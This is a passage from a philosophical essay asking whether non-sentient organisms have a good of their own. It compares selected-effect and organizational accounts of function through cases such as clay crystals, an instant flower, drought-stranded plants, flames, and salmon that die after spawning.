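Bedau's other example is harder to answer, because it does involve copying. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith suggested that clay crystals might evolve. A crystal grows by adding layers, and a new layer may repeat the irregularities of the layer beneath. When the crystal breaks, its pieces grow with the same pattern. If one pattern makes crystals break more readily into pieces that can grow, crystals with that pattern will become more common. The crystals would then have variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction, which are all that natural selection requires.

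Suppose that crystals with the brittle pattern copy themselves 1.1 times per cycle, so that ten become eleven, while a rival type only replaces itself, at a rate of 1.0. If p₀ is the brittle type's share of the population at the start, its share after n cycles is

pₙ = p₀ × 1.1ⁿ / (p₀ × 1.1ⁿ + 1 − p₀)

If 10 of 1,000 crystals, or 1 per cent, are brittle at the start, then after 25 cycles there are about 108 brittle crystals and still 990 of the others, so the brittle share is roughly 10 per cent. After 50 cycles there are about 1,174 brittle crystals, a share of about 54 per cent, and after 100 cycles the share is over 99 per cent. A flood that washed away half of each type would not change the shares.

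The brittle pattern is now common because it made earlier crystals break. On the selected-effect account, breaking is therefore its function, and a crystal that has the pattern but does not break is malfunctioning. Yet breaking does not seem to benefit the crystal or anything else in this process, and it is hard to believe that gluing a broken crystal back together would harm it.

Basl's definition applies to organisms, so strictly speaking it gives crystals no ends, but Moosavi sees no reason to treat other things with a history of selection differently. Basl would have difficulty giving one, because he and Sandler refused to restrict having a good of one's own to living things on the ground that nobody had explained why being alive should make the difference. A defender could instead require that selection has built up many parts that work together, which would exclude crystals. But the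 organism's ends would then depend at least partly on how it is organised, and not only on its history.

The remaining option is to say that the crystals have ends. Moosavi replies that one can define "end" so that this is true, but then we need a further argument that reaching an end benefits anything. She thinks no description of past causes could provide that argument by itself. The fact that a thing exists because its predecessors did something does not imply that doing the same is good for it.

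Bedau concluded that an account of purposes has to refer to value. On his view, something happens for the sake of an end only if it happens because the end is in some way good. This would explain why the crystals have no purposes, but it is awkward for biocentrists, who want to work out what is good for an organism from its purposes. If Bedau is right, they must know what is good for it before they can say what its purposes are.

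### A flower with no ancestors

Other thought experiments describe things that, unlike the crystals, seem to have a good but lack the right kind of history. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, turning it into an exact physical replica of him. Davidson used this "Swampman" to ask about thought and meaning, but the example raises the same problem for organs. Swampman's heart pumps exactly as Davidson's did, but it was not copied from any earlier heart and did not arise by selection.

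Millikan accepted that the organs of such a double would have no proper functions. She compared the double to fool's gold, which only looks like gold. In the real world, anything as intricate as a heart has a history of selection, so its intricacy is excellent evidence that it has a purpose. But intricacy doesn't give it that purpose, just as turning litmus paper red doesn't make something an acid. She concluded that no part of the double could be defective, because there would be no standard for it to fall short of.

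Basl and Sandler discuss an "instant" flower, which avoids questions about minds. Chance brings together a flower identical in every internal respect to one that evolved. It makes nectar, attracts bees and turns sunlight into sugar. Since it has no history of either selection or design, it has no ends on their account, and so nothing can be good or bad for it. If someone pours acid on both flowers, both shrivel, but only the evolved flower suffers a harm. (Swampman, like any creature with a mind, would still have the interests that come with having one.)

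This conflicts with two principles that many people find obvious. Basl and Sandler call them equivalence theses:

- Strong equivalence: if two things are intrinsically identical, either both have a good of their own or neither does, and if both do, the same things are good for them.
- Weak equivalence: if two things are intrinsically identical, either both have a good of their own or neither does.

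The instant flower violates both theses, while an engineered flower would violate only the strong one, on Basl's view that design can give a thing ends. Suppose engineers build an exact copy of a wild flower from raw chemicals and intend its nectar to feed bees. Some bees bite through the base of a flower and take the nectar without touching the pollen. The nectar then fails to do what it is for in the wild flower but succeeds in the engineered copy. Both flowers have a good, but its content differs. On Varner's view the engineered flower would have no biological interests, which was one of Basl's reasons for extending the account to design.

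Basl and Sandler admit that the equivalence theses are intuitive, but they find it even more plausible that acid rain is bad for maples, and they know of no explanation for this except the history of selection. They would rather give up the theses than the only available explanation. Their argument is weaker if there is another explanation, and defenders of the organizational account believe they have one. But someone who is sure that acid would be as bad for the instant flower as for its evolved twin has reason to think that acid is bad for flowers because of something the two share.

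Basl uses two further examples to make this consequence easier to accept. The first is from Neander, who imagined winged lions that suddenly pop into existence and argued that we could not determine what their wings were for without knowing something about their history. That seems correct, since the wings might be for flight, cooling or display. But a winged lion that finds no water will die of thirst whatever its wings are for, and it isn't clear that we need to know about its ancestors to see that this is bad for it. In Basl's second example, he throws gears over his shoulder and they happen to land in the arrangement of a working clock. He says that this "instant clock" is not for telling the time. Most people would probably agree, but a clock's purpose depends on somebody wanting to know the time. Biocentrists deny that a flower's ends depend on anybody's wants, so we may not be able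 to infer much about flowers from the clock.

### A change of climate

Defining an organism's interests by what its traits were selected for raises a problem even for ordinary evolved plants. Selection favoured a trait for what it did in the past, whereas a benefit happens to an organism now or later. McShane argues that the effect a trait was selected for benefits the organism only when circumstances are favourable, and that this overlap does not justify defining interests in terms of selection.

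Her example is a plant whose stomata, the pores in its leaves, let out a lot of water vapour. The plant's ancestors lived in a warm, moist climate, where rapid evaporation cooled them and water was easy to replace. Selection favoured stomata of this shape because they released water quickly. Then the climate turns cool and dry. The plant no longer needs cooling and can barely replace the water it loses, but the function of its stomata is still to release water quickly. If the plant's good consists in its parts performing their functions, it is good for the plant to dry out. Even the ability to lose water quickly would bring no advantage in the new climate, and maintaining it would probably use some of the plant's resources.

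McShane describes the underlying principle as "deeply conservative" because it implies that what worked for an organism's ancestors is best for its future. She thinks a backward-looking account may still be right for functions. Biologists use functions to explain why a trait exists, and only past events can explain that. But when we ask whether something will benefit a plant, we are not asking why the plant has its traits. Her argument assumes that dying is bad for a plant if anything is. A sentientist would dispute this assumption, though a biocentrist can hardly object to it.

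In 1987, John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter proposed a forward-looking account of functions, in which a trait's function is whatever effect raises its bearer's propensity to survive and reproduce. The instant flower's nectar would therefore have a function from the start. But how much a trait helps depends on where the organism lives, so they specified its natural habitat, which they defined partly by recent history. Their account would then have the same problem as before with a plant stranded by a change of climate. McShane suggests using the plant's current and future surroundings instead, though she still objects to counting reproduction as part of what is good for the individual.

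Basl still appeals to history, but replies that one trait can serve several "nested" ends. He draws on the philosophers Richard Goode and Paul Griffiths, who argued that biologists can correctly describe the same selected effect at different levels. Selection favoured the stomata because they lost water quickly. It also favoured them because they lost water at a rate that suited the surroundings, which helped the plants survive and reproduce. In the dry climate, losing water quickly still achieves the narrowest of these ends but frustrates the others. Basl leaves open which end should have priority.

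McShane answers that an account of interests must settle this. If losing water quickly is killing the plant, the broader ends must take priority, and the narrower ones can count only when they serve the broader ones. She adds that even this revised account cannot accommodate new traits. Suppose a random mutation in a single plant makes its stomata close as soon as the soil dries, and the plant survives a drought that kills its neighbours. No earlier plant behaved this way, so selection has never favoured the behaviour and it isn't a function of the stomata. McShane concludes that the behaviour cannot be among the plant's interests, although it saved the plant's life.

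The mutation is a serious problem for Varner, who identifies biological interests with the functions of an organism's parts. It is less clearly a problem for Basl, who defines something as good for a plant if it promotes one of the plant's ends. Only the end has to have been selected. Watering a pot plant is good for it even if nobody ever watered its ancestors. If survival is one of the plant's ends, even a new mutation that helps it survive is good for it.

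But this defence leaves much less for history to explain. It implies that the stomata or the mutation are good for the plant if they help it survive in its current climate, and we can check that without knowing what its ancestors' stomata did. We need the ancestors only to explain why survival is one of the plant's ends at all. The instant flower makes even that doubtful, because in a drought it would wilt for the same physical reasons as its evolved twin, and the same change to its stomata would save it.

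## Self-maintenance as a source of purposes

The instant flower has no ancestors, but its parts depend on one another just as the parts of its evolved twin do. The leaves make sugar that feeds the roots, and the roots take up water that keeps the leaves from wilting. Some philosophers think this kind of dependence is enough to give a living thing purposes, whatever its history.

### Kant's natural purposes

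Immanuel Kant set out an early version of the idea in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). He called something a natural purpose if its parts are possible only through their relation to the whole and if they also produce one another. A watch meets only the first condition, because the watchmaker shaped every wheel to suit the whole, but no wheel makes another and the watch cannot replace one that breaks. A tree meets both conditions. It turns what it takes from the soil and air into its own substance, and it grows the leaves it needs to stay alive.

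Kant thought that people can make sense of a tree only by comparing it with the work of a designer. He attributed this to the limits of human understanding and did not conclude that trees really have purposes. A botanist who asks what each part of a tree is for will make discoveries, but those discoveries do not prove that the parts have purposes.

This caution makes it doubtful that Kant's view can support biocentrists, who need an organism's goals to be facts about the organism. Corti (2022), in *The ‘Is’ and the ‘Ought’ of the Animal Organism*, reports that defenders of the organizational account of function often treat Kant as its founder, and argues that Hegel belongs to the same tradition. Hegel told students in 1828 that what one organ secretes nourishes the others, so every organ is both an end and a means. The modern defenders accept this picture and go further than Kant, holding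 that the standards for an organism's parts are objective and do not depend on an observer.

### Closure and differentiation

On the organizational account, a part's function is how it helps to sustain a self-maintaining system that in turn sustains the part. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, build up to this definition from simpler physical systems. A candle flame vaporises wax, keeps the vapour hot enough to burn, and sets up a current of air that brings in oxygen and carries away waste gases. The flame thus maintains the conditions for the burning that produces it, and Mossio and colleagues call this circular dependence organizational closure. A system that is closed in this sense still needs energy and matter to keep passing through it.

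They also require the system to be organizationally differentiated, meaning that it produces distinct structures that each help to maintain it in a different way. A flame doesn't qualify, even though it contains many kinds of molecule, because together they produce a single pattern. A cell, by contrast, builds a membrane, which keeps the chemicals inside at workable concentrations, and DNA, which serves as a template for replacing proteins that decay quickly.

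A trait has a function, on this account, if it meets three conditions:

- The trait contributes to maintaining the organization of a system.
- That organization helps to produce and maintain the trait.
- The system is organizationally differentiated.

The heart meets all three conditions, so pumping blood is its function. Pumping blood brings nutrients to the body's tissues, removes their waste and helps keep the body's temperature and acidity stable. The body uses some of those nutrients to repair the heart muscle, so the heart can go on pumping. The body also builds lungs, kidneys and many other structures that help maintain it in other ways.

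Wright's formula, that the heart is there because it pumps blood, also fits this loop. Millikan objected that Wright's "because" did not refer to the past, but in this loop it does, since yesterday's pumping fed the muscle that is beating today. This past is the history of the individual heart, though, not of its ancestors' hearts.

The second condition distinguishes functions from things that are merely useful. Oxygen helps keep an animal alive, but the animal doesn't produce it, so Mossio and colleagues call it useful without attributing a function to it.

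### What changes without ancestors

Because the loop runs within one life, an organism can have functional parts without any history of selection. Strictly, Swampman's heart has no function at the instant lightning creates him, because his body has not yet done anything to maintain it. The heart acquires a function as soon as his body starts feeding and repairing it.

The account also works well for McShane's plant, which evolved in a moist climate and now has to live in a dry one. Losing water quickly no longer helps keep the plant alive, so it is no longer a function of the stomata. If a mutation makes one plant's stomata close when the soil dries, closing can already be a function in that plant. The account works for clay crystals too. The brittle pattern spreads because it breaks crystals, but breaking does nothing to maintain the crystal that breaks, so it is not a function.

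Mossio and colleagues expect their account and the selected-effect account to agree in many cases, because an organism's most basic arrangements are probably also its oldest. When a trait has stopped doing what selection favoured, they say that it used to have a function.

Malfunction is harder for them to explain. A heart too diseased to pump no longer meets the first condition, so it seems to have lost its function, as it does on Cummins's account. Mossio and colleagues reply that a trait is dysfunctional if it fails to make the contribution that defines its function in systems of the same class. They define classes by how systems maintain themselves, and they admit that the classification depends partly on context. The standard for this heart therefore comes partly from other organisms. Millikan used ancestors to settle what is normal, and anyone who doesn't use ancestors needs another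 way to decide which organisms and conditions to compare this heart with.

The account also counts many effects as functions. Mossio and colleagues say that a nose's primary function is to warm and moisten air, but that it may have a secondary function of holding up glasses, for people whose way of staying alive includes wearing them. Even the heart's thumping could have a secondary function, since it helps doctors make diagnoses. A biocentrist might not object, because a sound that helps a doctor find a faulty valve benefits the patient.

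Reproductive organs fit this account less well because an animal can live without them. Mossio and colleagues accept that these organs have no function in relation to the individual. *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011) extends the account to cover them.

### Holm's theory of interests

In *Biological Interests, Normative Functions, and Synthetic Biology* (2012), the philosopher Sune Holm used the organizational account to replace Varner's definition of biological interests. Holm proposed that an organism that cannot feel has an interest in something if and only if it contributes to the organism's self-maintenance. A cherry tree has an interest in sunlight because it uses the light to make the sugar it lives on, even though sunlight is not part of the tree and has no function in it. Someone who blocks that light by building a tall shed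 beside the tree acts against one of its interests.

One of four advantages Holm claims over Varner is that his definition covers organisms without a history of selection, such as an imagined cell that scientists assemble from non-living chemicals. If its membrane stops controlling what enters and leaves, the cell will die, just as a yeast cell would. On Varner's definition, nothing has gone wrong for the assembled cell. Its descendants would acquire interests only if they came to vary in ways that selection could act on. Varner knew that his definition excluded some possible organisms and accepted that his case for biocentrism was "partial".

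Holm also thinks his theory is easier to apply, because biologists often cannot reconstruct what selection favoured in an organism's ancestors but can study how the organism works now. He is right that this is easier, though it is still a large task. Rider notes in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model* that organizational theorists themselves consider a complete description of an organism's mutually dependent parts usually unavailable. However, biologists can discover that a tree depends on water without a complete description.

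The third advantage of Holm's theory is that it distinguishes organisms from artifacts. A thermostat does not repair its own wiring, and a car does not find its own fuel, so on his theory organisms have interests in a sense that these machines do not. He concedes that engineers might one day build robots complex enough to maintain themselves. He answers that the contrast between organisms and artifacts is an empirical claim, which can be true of all artifacts so far even if future ones prove to be exceptions.

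Finally, Holm argues that on his theory, what a part is supposed to do can't conflict with what is good for the organism, because a part has a task only in relation to the survival of the whole. He contrasts this with Varner's theory, using the example of the oncomouse, a laboratory mouse with a gene that makes it prone to cancer. Scientists selected the gene because it causes cancer, so Holm thinks Varner must say that the gene is supposed to cause it. This is a weak example against Varner, who grounds biological functions in natural selection and could reply that breeding in a laboratory doesn't count. McShane's plant avoids this problem, because natural selection did favour the stomata that are now drying it out.

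### Flames and hurricanes

Holm recognised that his theory seems to give interests to some nonliving things. Oxygen helps a flame maintain itself, so by his reasoning the flame has an interest in oxygen.

A hurricane maintains itself on a larger scale. Warm, moist air rises near its centre, where the water vapour condenses and releases heat, which drives the air further upwards. The pressure at the surface falls, drawing in more moist air, and the strengthening wind speeds up evaporation from the sea. A hurricane that moves over land loses its main source of moisture and soon weakens. If a system has an interest in whatever helps to maintain it, a hurricane has an interest in staying over warm water.

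Mossio and colleagues count both flames and hurricanes as closed systems under their 2009 definition of closure. They deny that the parts of either have functions because they think neither system is differentiated. This is convincing for a flame but less so for a hurricane. Air moving in over the sea gathers moisture, air rising around the eye releases heat, and air flowing out at the top makes room for more. These look like different contributions made in different places. A defender could reply that all this air forms one current, and that the storm doesn't build separate structures as a cell builds a membrane.

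Even if that reply works, it concerns only the parts, and biocentrists want to know whether the whole has goals. On the 2009 account, closure alone is enough for the whole to have goals. The account therefore implies that a flame has goals and is supposed to do something, although none of its parts has a function.

Later versions of the theory define closure more strictly, in terms of constraints. A constraint influences a process without being altered by it while the process takes place. As Corti explains, the standard example is an enzyme, which speeds up a chemical reaction without being changed by it. The cell has to make the enzyme through reactions that other constraints control. A system has closure in the stricter sense when its constraints depend on one another in this way and together maintain the system.

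A flame doesn't seem to meet this requirement. Its wick acts as a constraint by drawing up melted wax, but the flame slowly burns the wick rather than making it. For Rider, closure distinguishes organisms from flames and similar physical systems. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, consider closure outside biology highly unlikely, though they allow that symbioses or ecosystems might have it. They say it is still controversial whether self-organising physical systems show some simpler kind of self-determination.

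The stricter definition puts the boundary roughly where most people would want it, but it is not obvious why that boundary should affect whether a thing has goals. On the 2009 account, a system is supposed to do something because it would otherwise cease to exist, and this is as true of a flame as of a cell. The difference is that a cell's survival depends on many structures that maintain one another, while a flame's depends on a simpler circle of processes. Someone who thinks that only the cell has goals needs to explain why the more complicated kind of dependence creates a standard when the simpler kind does not.

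Holm considered making differentiation a requirement for having interests, but chose instead to accept that flames and hurricanes have them. He thought this was tolerable because philosophers who explain purposes in scientific terms may discover that the concept applies to unexpected things, and because having interests does not by itself make something morally considerable. His theory therefore doesn't imply that anyone has obligations to flames.

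The second reason makes the result less alarming, but it creates a serious problem for biocentrists. If a flame and a flower have interests in the same sense, biocentrists cannot say that the flower deserves consideration simply because it has interests. They must find some other difference between the two, a question Holm left for another paper. His tolerance of this result is also surprising, because he assumes elsewhere in the article that attributing interests to thermostats would refute biocentrism. He took that assumption from Varner for the sake of argument, but a reader who finds it absurd that a thermostat has interests will probably feel the same about a candle flame.

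### A disorder that maintains itself

The philosopher Justin Garson argued in 2017 that organizational theories are too liberal even when they require both closure and differentiation. His main example was panic disorder, in which a person notices a racing heart, takes it for a sign of catastrophe and has a panic attack. Afterwards they worry about having another and watch their body more closely, so they notice more sensations that could set one off. They may also avoid the place where the attack happened, so they have fewer chances to learn that nothing terrible will happen there.

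The watchfulness and the avoidance each help the disorder persist, in different ways, and the disorder keeps both going. Garson concluded that an organizational theorist would have to say both behaviors have functions. Yet doctors regard panic disorder as something going wrong.

A defender could answer that he has picked the wrong system. Mossio and colleagues' definition requires a trait to help maintain the organization that maintains the trait. A person's body maintains the nerve cells involved in their fear and avoidance, but fear of a harmless supermarket doesn't help keep the person alive. The avoidance therefore has no function in relation to the person.

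Garson's example works only if the disorder counts as a system. There is some reason to deny this, since the disorder builds no tissue and depends on the person's body for all its material parts. A tapeworm also depends on another animal's body, but it builds and repairs its own. This seems a fair reply, though it relies on the idea that a self-maintaining system must produce its own material parts. A theorist who wants to extend the account to ecosystems may not be able to apply that requirement strictly.

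Rider defends the theory differently, by interpreting closure as a very general model rather than a definition that counterexamples could refute. Researchers make the model more specific when they apply it. One group has used it to study how breast tissue forms, by growing cells in a three-dimensional culture and varying the constraints on them, such as the supply of nutrients and the mechanical forces between cells. Rider argues that the theory should be judged by how well it guides work like this. He considers the breadth that Garson complains of a normal result of building a general model.

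That may be a good defence of the theory as biology, but it doesn't help biocentrists much. A cancer researcher can use a model that also fits panic disorder, because the researcher already knows which system to study. Biocentrists want to use the theory to identify which things have interests. If it also fits things that have none, they need another way to tell the difference.

### Whether continuing is good

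Moosavi raises the same objection to organizational theories as to selected-effect theories. The loop between heart and body explains why the heart persists, but to infer that pumping blood is good for anything, we have to add the assumption that it is good for the body or the heart to continue.

She adds that Bedau's stick, pinned to a rock by its own backwash, is a counterexample to the organizational account too. The stick is a poor counterexample to the full definition, because the backwash holds it in place without producing or repairing it. But her general objection doesn't depend on the stick, and applies even to a bacterium that repairs every part of itself.

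Mossio and colleagues had anticipated the demand for a standard. They argue that a self-maintaining system's activity has "intrinsic relevance for the system itself", because the system exists only as long as the activity has the right effects. A cell that stops repairing its membrane and replacing its proteins soon stops being a cell, whereas a stone can go on existing without doing anything. They conclude that the conditions a self-maintaining system needs in order to exist are also the norms for its activity.

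The appeal to self-maintenance improves on feedback alone, which could not make one set point right and another wrong. We can compare a cell's activity with what it must do to survive, which no observer chooses. The argument also distinguishes an organism from the solder in a thermostat, because only the organism acts to maintain the conditions it needs to exist.

But the standard is conditional. A cell must repair its membrane *if* it is to survive, and it doesn't follow that surviving is better for the cell. A bank run also keeps itself going, because customers who withdraw their savings make others fear that the bank will fail and withdraw theirs. The run must keep frightening people if it is to continue, yet nobody thinks that ending is bad for the run. A bank run lacks the differentiated structure of a cell, so Mossio and colleagues would give its parts no functions. But that structure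 isn't a premise of the argument from existence to norms.

Rider places the norm for each part under a "global norm of continuing to exist". If survival is good for a tree, the organizational account lets us work out from the tree's present condition, without knowing anything about its ancestors, that water and intact roots are good for it. But the account identifies only what will keep the tree alive. Biocentrists still have to defend the assumption that staying alive is good for it, with an argument that doesn't apply equally to a candle flame. Some philosophers influenced by the theory of autopoiesis, which defines living things by their continual production of themselves, hope to do this by showing that even simple organisms have a kind of concern for their own survival.

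## When survival and reproduction conflict

A soybean plant turns yellow and dies as its beans ripen. If a grower removes the pods while they are forming, the plant stays green longer. The two grounds that biocentrists rely on lead to opposite conclusions about whether this is good for the plant. If a plant's goals are the states that its self-regulation and self-maintenance tend to secure, removing the pods helps the plant keep reaching them. If its goals are whatever natural selection favoured among its ancestors, the grower has frustrated one of the most important, because selection favours traits that lead to more descendants.

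The two grounds conflict when an organism can leave more descendants by living a shorter life. Biologists have worked out roughly when that happens.

### Annuals and perennials

An annual plant sets seed once and dies within the year, whereas a perennial can set seed year after year. In 1954 the ecologist Lamont Cole compared how fast populations of the two kinds would grow. He concluded that an annual species' gain from becoming perennial would be "exactly equivalent to adding one individual to the average litter size" (quoted in Gleeson 1987, *Fitness, Reproductive Value, and Cole's Result*). An annual could therefore match a perennial by producing one extra seed. Biologists call this Cole's paradox, because if one more seed makes up for dying, it is hard to see why so many plants and animals survive to breed again.

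The explanation is that Cole had assumed adults and newborns were equally likely to survive, as *Life history strategies* points out. Charnov and Schaffer (1973), in *Life history consequences of natural selection*, corrected his result by allowing the two rates to differ. Let p be the probability that an adult perennial survives from one year to the next, and let c be the probability that a seed survives to bear seed itself the following year. If an annual makes Bₐ seeds, it leaves on average

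c × Bₐ

plants a year later. A perennial that makes Bₚ seeds leaves

c × Bₚ + p

where the p stands for the perennial itself. The two do equally well when

Bₐ = Bₚ + p/c

If p and c are equal, the annual needs one extra seed, as Cole said. But if four in five adults survive the year and only one seed in ten does, p is 0.8 and c is 0.1, and the annual needs eight extra seeds. A perennial with 10 seeds then leaves an average of 1.8 plants, counting itself, and so does an annual with 18 seeds. An annual with 19 seeds leaves 1.9. If equal numbers of these perennials and 19-seed annuals grew at those rates for ten years, there would be about 72 per cent more annuals than perennials.

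According to teaching notes from Brown University, this fits where plants grow. Many desert plants are annuals, because adults there have little chance of surviving, while perennials are common in the tropics. The model is simple, though. *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals* (Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez, 2026) reports that later models, which add crowding and changeable environments, give less straightforward predictions.

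In this calculation, the parent's survival counts only as a chance of having one more seed-bearing plant next year, which eight extra seeds also provide. If dying is also bad for the parent, the calculation doesn't include that loss.

### Animals that die after breeding

Biologists have reported about 5,000 animal species that breed only once, or roughly 0.5 per cent of all named species. Sockeye salmon, one of these species, feed at sea and then swim up a river to spawn. A male uses up nearly all his fat and a third of his protein in the process, and rising levels of the stress hormone cortisol help kill him soon afterwards. In an experiment published in 1961, O. H. Robertson castrated young kokanee, which are sockeye that live in lakes, and some lived about twice as long as kokanee normally do.

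Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez think Pacific salmon evolved this way because their migration is so long and dangerous that few fish could expect to repeat it, even if they saved some energy. Among Atlantic salmon, which can breed more than once, only about 4 per cent do on average. At that rate, in a population of steady size, a fish that put all its energy into one spawning would need to lay only about 4 per cent more eggs to leave as many descendants as one that could breed again.

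Male antechinuses, small insect-eating marsupials from Australia, die without any such journey. They mate over a few days when they are about 11 months old, for 12 to 14 hours at a time, and die within three weeks. In most mammals, cortisol limits its own release by negative feedback. In male antechinuses this feedback fails in the mating season, and cortisol rises until the immune system collapses and the tissues break down. Males die however many times they have mated, and only castrated males survive. Females share the males' nests and habitat but can live for two years and breed twice, so outside dangers don't seem to explain the males' deaths. Fisher and Salguero-Gómez attribute the deaths to intense competition between males to father young, so selection has in effect favoured males whose homeostasis breaks down.

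On the selected-effect account, dying need not be one of the antechinus's goals. Selection favoured the hormonal changes because they fuelled mating, and death may be only a side effect, like the heart's thumping. This explanation doesn't work for the male redback spider, who flips himself into the female's mouth while mating. If she eats him, he transfers sperm for longer and she is less likely to mate with another male. Being eaten is part of how the flip increased his ancestors' reproductive success, so Varner's definition seems to give him a biological interest in being eaten.

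Salmon and antechinuses can probably suffer, and if so, what is good for them also depends on how their lives feel. Basl and Holm offer their definitions only for organisms that cannot feel. But the same question arises for the soybean as for the castrated kokanee, and nobody can answer it by asking which life is more pleasant for the plant.

### Sterile workers and a gene that blocks pollen

When a honeybee worker stings a mammal, her barbed sting usually stays in its skin and she dies of the wound. She also gains no offspring by defending the hive, because workers rarely have any. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton explained that selection can still favour such behaviour because relatives carry copies of the same genes.

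The arithmetic is simpler for termites than for bees, because a termite shares on average half its genes with a full sibling, the same as with its own offspring. Suppose a gene causes a termite to give up having three young of its own and instead help its parents raise four more than they otherwise would. The gene will tend to spread, even if the helper leaves no descendants.

Biologists disagree about what goal, if any, this gives the worker. Woodford reports that Alan Grafen takes an individual's goal to be the spread of its heritable traits, through its own offspring or its relatives. Grafen has written that evolution's standard of good design is fitness, not longevity or happiness. He and Andy Gardner have also argued that a colony can itself become a purposive unit if there is almost no competition within it. The mathematical biologist Benjamin Allen and his co-authors deny that evolution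 generally maximises any quantity, and regard genes rather than individuals as the target of selection. One could therefore describe the stinging bee as failing to preserve herself, succeeding in spreading her genes through her relatives, or serving the goals of her colony.

A gene can also spread at the expense of the organism that carries it, as the t haplotype does in mice. In some thyme plants, a gene in the mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, stops the plant making pollen. A thyme plant inherits its mitochondria only from the plant that bore the seed, so pollen doesn't pass the gene on. Suppose an ordinary plant bears 100 seeds and its pollen fertilises another 100 on other plants. A plant without pollen might use the resources it saves to bear 110 seeds. It has 110 offspring instead of 200, but all 110 inherit its mitochondria, compared with 100 of the ordinary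 plant's offspring, so the gene spreads.

Unlike the t haplotype, which can kill its carrier, this gene doesn't make the plant any less healthy, so it harms the plant only if having offspring is part of the plant's good.

### Leaving reproduction out

McShane reports that Holm and the philosopher John Nolt both define an organism's good by survival alone. Nolt uses past selection to identify functions, but counts a function towards an organism's good only if it helps the organism survive. On either theory, removing the pods benefits the soybean, and losing its pollen does not harm the thyme plant.

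McShane argues that an organism's welfare cannot be the same thing as its reproductive success, because an organism can sacrifice its welfare to reproduce. She describes a plant as self-sacrificing if it responds to drought by putting all its energy into seeds and none into maintaining itself, so that it dies sooner but leaves more descendants. In evolution, survival matters only as a means to reproduction, but McShane thinks reproduction contributes to an organism's welfare only if it helps the organism survive.

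Her example is convincing against anyone who equates a plant's good with its reproductive success, but reproduction could still be part of that good. A mountaineer gives up comfort to reach a summit, and both comfort and achievement may be parts of a good life. Someone who thinks that setting seed is good for a plant will say that the plant in the drought has likewise exchanged one good for another. Calling the exchange a sacrifice of welfare assumes that setting seed isn't good for the plant.

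Leaving reproduction out also has an odd consequence for annuals. If only survival is good for a soybean, then flowering is bad for it, because flowering starts the process that kills it. Holm could accept this, since ageing is normal too and may still be bad for whatever ages. But it is not clear that a theory based on the plant's own present activity should favour survival over reproduction. For most of the plant's life, its activity helps to keep it alive, but in the last weeks much of that activity hastens its death, as the soybean breaks down proteins in its leaves and moves the nitrogen into the filling beans. An observer who knew nothing about evolution, and who inferred the plant's goals from what it reliably brings about, would probably count ripe seeds among them.

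### Groups, genes and organisms

Basl's definition handles the thyme gene and the t haplotype in the same way, by counting only selection among individual organisms. But this requires a reason for treating selection among organisms as special, and Basl's own *A Trilemma for Teleological Individualism* argues that biocentrists have not found one. The paper criticizes the view that organisms have ends while groups of organisms, such as colonies and ecosystems, do not. Defenders of this view usually base ends on natural selection, so they need selection to act only on organisms. Basl considers three views about what selection acts on, and thinks that none of them limits it to organisms in the way these defenders need.

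Conventionalists hold that there is no fact about which level selection acts on. A biologist can describe the same process as selection among genes, among individuals or sometimes among groups, and picks whichever description is most convenient. If ends depend on that choice, they depend on the biologist's purposes, which biocentrists want to avoid.

Multi-level realists hold that selection really acts at several levels. Basl's example is a species whose members pair for life, and in which some share their food and others don't. Suppose, for illustration, that two sharers paired together have five young each and two non-sharers paired together have three each. In a mixed pair, the non-sharer has six and the sharer has two. Selection within mixed pairs favours keeping one's food. But pairs of sharers produce ten young, mixed pairs eight and pairs of non-sharers six, so selection among pairs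 favours sharing. If selection gives organisms ends, it seems it can give pairs ends too.

Reductionists hold that selection at higher levels is really selection at a lower one. In Richard Dawkins's famous version, genes compete and organisms are their vehicles. Organisms could perhaps still have ends as vehicles, but groups can be vehicles too. The biologist George Williams argued instead that simplicity favours explaining traits by selection at the lowest level that can account for them. Basl replies that if groups meet the conditions for natural selection, recognising selection among them doesn't needlessly complicate the theory, and whether they do is a question for biologists.

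Basl doubts that whole species or ecosystems will qualify. Beehives, ant colonies and some close partnerships between species are better candidates. A biocentrist could accept this by holding that selection among organisms determines an organism's ends and selection among colonies determines a colony's. That would avoid the charge of arbitrarily favouring organisms, but some colonies would then have a good of their own, which many biocentrists have denied. It also isn't clear which of a honeybee worker's ends selection among individual bees could have produced, because her ancestors were queens and drones, none of which died defending a hive in this way.

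### Good salmon

The philosophers Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson, often called neo-Aristotelians, judge an organism by the way its species lives. As Woodford explains, Thompson thinks we can recognise what an organism is doing only by seeing how the activity fits into the life cycle of its species. We call a warbler's flight south "migration", rather than just movement, because we know how warblers live.

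Thompson calls general statements about a form of life, such as "warblers in New Hampshire migrate south at the end of summer", "Aristotelian categoricals". Such a statement could be true even if most warblers died before completing their life cycle, so it is not a statistic. It also sets a standard for warblers, so if one stays behind and starves, something has gone wrong with it. We can know this without knowing anything about natural selection. Foot adds that these statements describe a species during one period of its history.

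This approach treats reproduction as one vital activity among others, such as feeding and self-defence, with no single ultimate goal that they all serve. Woodford agrees, arguing that evolutionary biology gives us no reason to think the other activities are all for the sake of reproduction. Warblers fly south to find insects, and he thinks that fully answers what the flight is for.

Taylor judged what is good for an organism by a similar standard. In his view, a butterfly has had a good life if it developed normally from egg to adult and kept performing the normal functions of its species until it died. Wheeler (2005), in *Under Darwin's Cosh*, finds Aristotle's influence in this description. By Taylor's standard, a sockeye that reaches its river, spawns and dies has had a good life, but a castrated kokanee has not, however long it lives.

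This assumes that being a good salmon is the same as faring well, and one of Foot's own examples suggests otherwise. She said that there is something wrong with a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't help with the hunt. It may be a bad wolf, but it gets the meat without risking a kick from an elk, and its defect harms the other wolves instead. Similarly, a male redback that mates and then escapes may be a poor example of his species, yet it is hard to believe that escaping was bad for him.

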